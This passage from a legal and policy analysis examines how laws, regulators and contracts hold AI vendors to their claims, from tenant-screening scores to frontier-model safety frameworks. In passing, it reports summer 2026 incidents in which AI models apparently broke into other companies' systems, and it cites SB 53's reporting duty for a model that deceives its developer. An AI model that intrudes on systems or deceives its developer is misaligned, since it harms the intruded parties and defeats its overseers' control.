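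The FTC has not announced a complaint against either company. The subpoenas show what the agency wants to know, but they are not evidence that either company made a false claim.

Also on 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to limit OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

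These suits could cost much more than the earlier settlements. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That case concerned social media and alleged harm to children on a large scale, so it is little help in estimating what a false statement on a tenant-screening website would cost.

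### What deception law misses

IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces all made numerical or absolute claims. None of the three cases concerned a company that said it followed a set of principles. A vendor's lawyer could respond to these cases by replacing "zero bias" with "committed to fairness", which would reduce the legal risk without improving the product.

A vendor that says nothing about its system takes even less legal risk. An omission can be deceptive, particularly if it makes another statement misleading, but the FTC Act does not generally require vendors to publish error rates or describe an appeals process. If two vendors sell equally biased scores, regulators can more easily bring a case against the one that advertises fairness.

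Enforcement also usually comes after customers have relied on the claim. An order may stop a vendor from repeating the claim, but it does not help an applicant who lost a flat two years earlier. She cannot sue under Section 5, which only the FTC can enforce. Many state consumer laws allow private lawsuits, but she may have trouble showing that a claim aimed at landlords misled her.

The FTC's priorities also depend on who runs it. The agency is supposed to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but only two voted on the July 2026 proposal. In under two years, the FTC went from finalising an order over claims of "zero bias" to warning companies about changing outputs to comply with a state's AI law. State attorneys general partly offset such changes, since a vendor that sells nationally has to consider all of them. But they have their own priorities, and the eight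 lawsuits against OpenAI concern chatbots and children, not housing.

### Whether liability discourages useful disclosure

Companies can argue that liability for false claims will make them say less, because a regulator can test a published error rate but not a slogan. The FTC's investigation may strengthen this argument, since the agency made its demands after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to the summer's hacking incidents. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that the company should admit as little as possible.

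The argument is plausible, but the cases give it limited support. The FTC and Texas accused IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces of exaggerating how well their products worked, and pursued none of them for publishing an unflattering result. Staying silent did not clearly protect OpenAI and Anthropic either, since Walker reported that the investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents they had not previously disclosed.

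Removing liability might lead to more statements about fairness, but landlords would have less reason to believe them, because Grossman's argument for honest disclosure depends on a ban on lying.

A vendor can usually limit its risk by making specific claims. For example, it could state that it tested version 3.2 of its score on 40,000 applicants in March, that the gap in rejection rates between voucher holders and other applicants was four percentage points, and that it did not test how landlords used the score. Such a statement would be hard to call deceptive as long as the vendor did the test properly and kept the records, and it would be far more useful to a landlord than a claim to follow the Blueprint.

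This does not remove the risk for honest companies. A vendor might report one reasonable measure of fairness, and a regulator might think customers understood the claim to mean another. Paying lawyers to check every published figure is also harder for a start-up than for Google. The law could protect companies that publish their methods and results in good faith, while keeping them fully liable for claims they know to be false. American securities law does something similar for financial forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Companies often respond with pages of standard warnings, so a version for AI would work better if companies had to publish the test itself to be protected.

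## Principles turned into legal duties and contract terms

Consumer protection law applies to the claims a vendor chooses to make. Legislatures can also require vendors and landlords to disclose certain information, and customers can write a vendor's claims into a contract. Several of these duties overlap with the Blueprint's principles, and one predates them by decades.

### Reasons for refusing credit

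American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score", and the reasons must be factors it considered. Regulation B has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's refusals would have to use a different model.

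This is close to the valid explanation that the Blueprint asks for, but a lender still has some choice about which reasons to give. The regulation's official commentary accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and she scores 37:

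| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 12 | 30 | 28 |
| Income | 17 | 20 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 12 | 14 |

She lost the most points on payment history when compared with applicants who just passed, and on income when compared with all applicants (18 points in each case). Both reasons would be honest, but she might respond to the first by looking for an error in her records and to the second by asking for a smaller loan. The calculation also assumes a model that adds up points. A lender using a neural network would have to estimate each factor's influence with a method such as SHAP, which has its own problems.

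Renters are entitled to less. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening report must name the company that supplied it and explain that the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. The screening company then normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. The applicant might find an old eviction filing in the report, but the landlord does not have to say that the filing was the reason for the rejection or that software scored the applicant.

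### California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator finalized rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about housing, jobs, lending, education and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them. If they ask, it must explain the technology's logic and how that led to the outcome. It must also let them opt out or give them an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some decisions about hiring and work.

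The rules apply only when the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. They do not cover a landlord if someone on staff knows how to interpret the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The landlord decides privately whether these conditions are met, much as New York City employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring software.

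Colorado uses a broader test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers a score if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision. A landlord who gives the score real weight would have to comply even if they read every file. The law names residential leases, whereas it is debatable whether the Blueprint's list of sensitive domains includes housing.

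The landlord must give notice before using the score, although a prominent link or posting near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The bill does not clearly require the landlord to say which record lowered her score. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by the date the law takes effect, and those rules could settle whether the landlord has to identify the record.

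She can also ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a person to reconsider the refusal. The correction right does not cover scores or predictions, so she could have a wrong eviction record fixed but could not insist on a new score. Human review is available only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which small and large landlords will interpret differently.

The definition of that review is stricter than most. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the score's limitations and the main factors behind it. The experiments on risk scores suggest that telling people not to defer to a score will achieve little by itself. Requiring them to look at primary evidence is more promising, because a reviewer who has to read a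 receipt for the disputed rent has something to weigh against the score.

Colorado also addressed SafeRent's defence that the landlord made the decision. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Contract terms that protect either company from the consequences of its own discrimination are void. Holland & Knight (2026) said this change required an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

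Enforcement is the weak part of Colorado's new law. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any correctable violation before suing, unless the office can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. A landlord who violates the law through carelessness therefore risks little by waiting for notice before correcting the violation. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would require another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

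### The EU's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them using the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

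It is hard to say whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which left Article 86 unchanged and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). But the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the section that defines which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so it has nothing to explain. An applicant could answer that an annex already lists the uses in question, and that legislators chose to leave Article 86 unchanged when they rewrote many other articles.

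As amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design, which gives it a reason not to make improvements.

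The annex covers hiring and credit scoring but does not name private renting, so a rejected tenant might have to show that her score actually assessed her creditworthiness. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A sentence confirming that software played a part would not be enough. Article 86 gives no right to a human reviewer, but EU data protection law already does for significant decisions that are solely automated.

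| | Notice | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | before or during use, naming who is responsible | with the decision or soon after, and valid | opt-out "where appropriate", plus a person who can correct the decision |
| US credit law | after a refusal; need not mention software | principal reasons, given or available on request | none, but people can dispute data in a credit report |
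| California | before use | on request: the logic and how it led to the outcome | opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado | before use; a public posting is enough | within 30 days: the decision and the system's role | on request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| EU, Article 86 | none in this article | on request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | none in this article |

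Of the four laws in the table, only the credit rules plainly entitle someone to be told the specific factors that counted against her. They are also the only ones that give a rejected applicant a well-established right to sue for damages in an American court.

### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Three American states require each of the largest AI developers to publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The states do not prescribe the safeguards, but California can fine a company that does not follow the framework it published.

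The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, justifies its requirements on the grounds that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law would almost certainly not cover a tenant-screening vendor.

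A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks from using models internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them.

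Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Several kinds of incident count only if somebody was hurt. If a model broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, as in the incidents of summer 2026, the developer might not have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

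Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful, and a large developer may not misstate whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company just large enough to face the heavier duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

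The law penalizes a company for ignoring a safeguard it has published, which the pledges to the White House did not. But a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could still drop a promise to pause. Journalists and investors can at least read the justification, which may embarrass the company. A company that writes a vague framework also has less to comply with.

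Employees may be the most likely to notice a false statement. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the deterrence formula, this raises the chance of detection without state inspections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators removed outside audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts and reduced the fines. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services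 to administer the law. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could demand more detail if the first frameworks are thin.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois restored the audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers the same large developers, requires incident reports, and sets a separate maximum penalty for repeat violations. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

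Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls. These audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The Act also has requirements on conflicts of interest and on publishing the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

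Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An outside auditor now does the checking, but the company still writes much of what the auditor checks, as under the Joint Commitment. It also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial. Even so, the Illinois law improves on those in California and New York because a company can no longer claim to follow its framework without an independent check.

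### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A law can also give a safe harbour to companies that follow a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, has a safe harbour that refers to NIST, but it is narrower than vendors sometimes suggest.

The Texas law bans a short list of uses, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Fines start at $10,000 for a fixable violation left unfixed and reach $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation itself in certain ways, such as by testing the system, including trying to make it misbehave. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another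 recognised framework for managing AI risk.

A company cannot escape liability just by having a written NIST policy. It must also have found the problem, so its practice matters to some degree. But the law does not specify how to judge substantial compliance with a framework that NIST says is not a checklist. A company could assemble its documents after the attorney general's first letter and argue that they reflect what it had been doing all along. A dated test result or a record of a withdrawn model version would be much better evidence, and the attorney general can ask for information about how a company evaluates and monitors its system.

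The defence is also of limited use because the Texas law bans only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A vendor whose score unintentionally rejects too many Black applicants has probably not violated the ban, so it doesn't need the defence. A vendor that rejected them deliberately would struggle to claim that its internal review had discovered the violation. The defence would not protect either vendor against claims under federal housing law.

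Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so the law changes whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote by Texas legislators. If NIST removed a recommendation, companies could stop following it and still keep the defence.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI act gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and found and fixed their own violations. GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services, notes that the defence was removed along with the duties it applied to. Under the replacement act, even full compliance with the act's own requirements is no defence to a discrimination claim. This removes the temptation to collect certificates for legal protection, but it also removes a reason to adopt a risk framework. A better safe harbour, which none of these laws has tried, might cover only a specific version of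 a product whose tests an independent auditor had repeated.

### The federal effort against state AI laws

Colorado rewrote its law while the federal government was opposing state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the original act was due to start in February 2026 and was later delayed to 30 June. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones, and threatened some of those states' broadband funding.

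A federal lawsuit against the Colorado act followed, and a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which no longer requires companies to carry out impact assessments or take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal campaign and the EU's decision to delay its own rules among the concerns that led to the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's legal challenge could still delay the new law.

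An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The episode in Colorado suggests that pressure from the administration can work even without a ruling or a statute.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI products cross state borders and that fifty sets of requirements would burden start-ups more than Google. They also object that a large state such as California can in effect set policy for people who did not elect its legislators. The administration adds that rules against disparate impact may push companies to alter accurate outputs. This concern prompted the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026.

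Defenders of state laws reply that, for now, the alternative to state rules is mostly no rules. They argue that Congress can learn from states that try different approaches, and that a state attorney general can act when federal priorities change. They also see little reason for people refused an apartment in Denver to wait for a national consensus.

The complaint about conflicting rules is stronger for automated decisions than for frontier models. A landlord with buildings in Denver and Los Angeles has to apply two definitions of when a score matters, and may have to offer an opt-out in one city but not the other. The three frontier laws, by contrast, use nearly the same definitions because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. If Congress or a federal agency writes an incident-reporting standard at least as strict in substance as California's, California can accept compliance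 with it instead, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

### Federal purchasing rules

A government can also impose conditions as a customer, without passing a law. In three 2025 memoranda, the White House budget office told federal agencies how to use and buy AI.

Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, which include testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, and human review and appeals where appropriate. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and dropped the earlier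 version's opt-out, but it still makes several of the Blueprint's ideas binding on agencies. The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies some discretion over which systems are covered, since an official can describe almost any score as one factor among many.

M-25-22, issued the same day, covers contracts. Agencies should secure the right to test and monitor what they buy, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and avoid terms that make it hard to change supplier. A vendor selling a high-impact system has to supply enough information for the agency to do its own assessment, and a vendor that refuses may lose the contract to one that agrees.

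M-26-04, from December 2025, applies to large language models and carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias evaluation results or details of how the vendor adjusted the model after training, but they should not normally demand the model's weights.

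The two principles are at least as hard to turn into criteria as anything in the Blueprint, and much of the evidence is the vendor's own description of its product. But the remedies are stronger. The contract must make compliance a material condition of payment. If the vendor doesn't correct a breach in a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. A vendor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid could also be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the recovery. That liability is a far larger threat than an FTC order without a fine. However, enforcement could be arbitrary without an agreed definition of a neutral answer, and an agency could call answers it dislikes a breach.

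### A private contract for a tenant score

Private buyers can use similar terms, and they need to because a vendor's standard contract often disclaims all warranties and excludes statements on its website. A landlord who bought a score because the vendor "follows the AI Bill of Rights" might find that the contract doesn't include that claim.

A better contract would start from the self-assessment and turn the answers that matter most into warranties, which are promises of fact that entitle the buyer to a remedy if they are untrue. For a tenant score, the main terms might be:

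1. **Product.** The warranties cover version 3.2 of the score, used as the vendor's instructions describe.
2. **Fairness.** Among applicants with similar payment records, the rejection rate for voucher holders is no more than four percentage points above the rate for others, measured by a method set out in an annex.
3. **Human review.** A trained reviewer replies to any applicant who contests a score within two working days, and a correction reaches every copy of the record.
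4. **Evidence.** The vendor keeps test results, version histories and appeal records for three years.
5. **Audit.** The landlord may appoint an independent auditor once a year and after any major update. The auditor chooses the sample. The vendor pays if the audit finds a breach, and the landlord pays if it does not.
6. **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new version and repeats the fairness test before release.
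7. **Remedies.** The vendor has 30 days to fix a breach. It refunds the fees for the period affected, rescores the applicants concerned, and tells the landlord whose result changed. If it fails, the landlord can leave without penalty.

The fairness term needs care because a small audit can't measure the gap in rejection rates precisely. If an auditor compares 500 voucher holders with 500 other applicants and about 30% are rejected, the measured gap could be wrong by nearly six percentage points in either direction, so the audit could not reliably distinguish a gap of four points from one of eight. Getting within two points would take about 4,000 applicants in each group, more than most landlords see. The annex should therefore let the auditor use pooled data from many of the vendor's customers, and it should state what happens if the result is inconclusive.

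The landlord might also want the vendor to pay any damages for discrimination. In Colorado, such a clause would be void to the extent that it covered the landlord's own conduct, although either company could still buy insurance. The warranty, refund and right to end the contract do not depend on shifting that liability, so they should be less likely to be void.

A large property company could probably negotiate most of these terms, but a landlord with two flats will get the standard contract unless a landlords' association or a public housing agency bargains on their behalf. Some landlords also won't want the audit, because a report that finds bias could be used as evidence against them in court.

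The rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between the vendor and the landlord, so she normally cannot enforce the two-day review, and a refund of the landlord's fees does not help her. The contract could name applicants as beneficiaries with the right to enforce the human review clause. Vendors would resist this because every applicant the landlord rejects could then enforce the clause against them.
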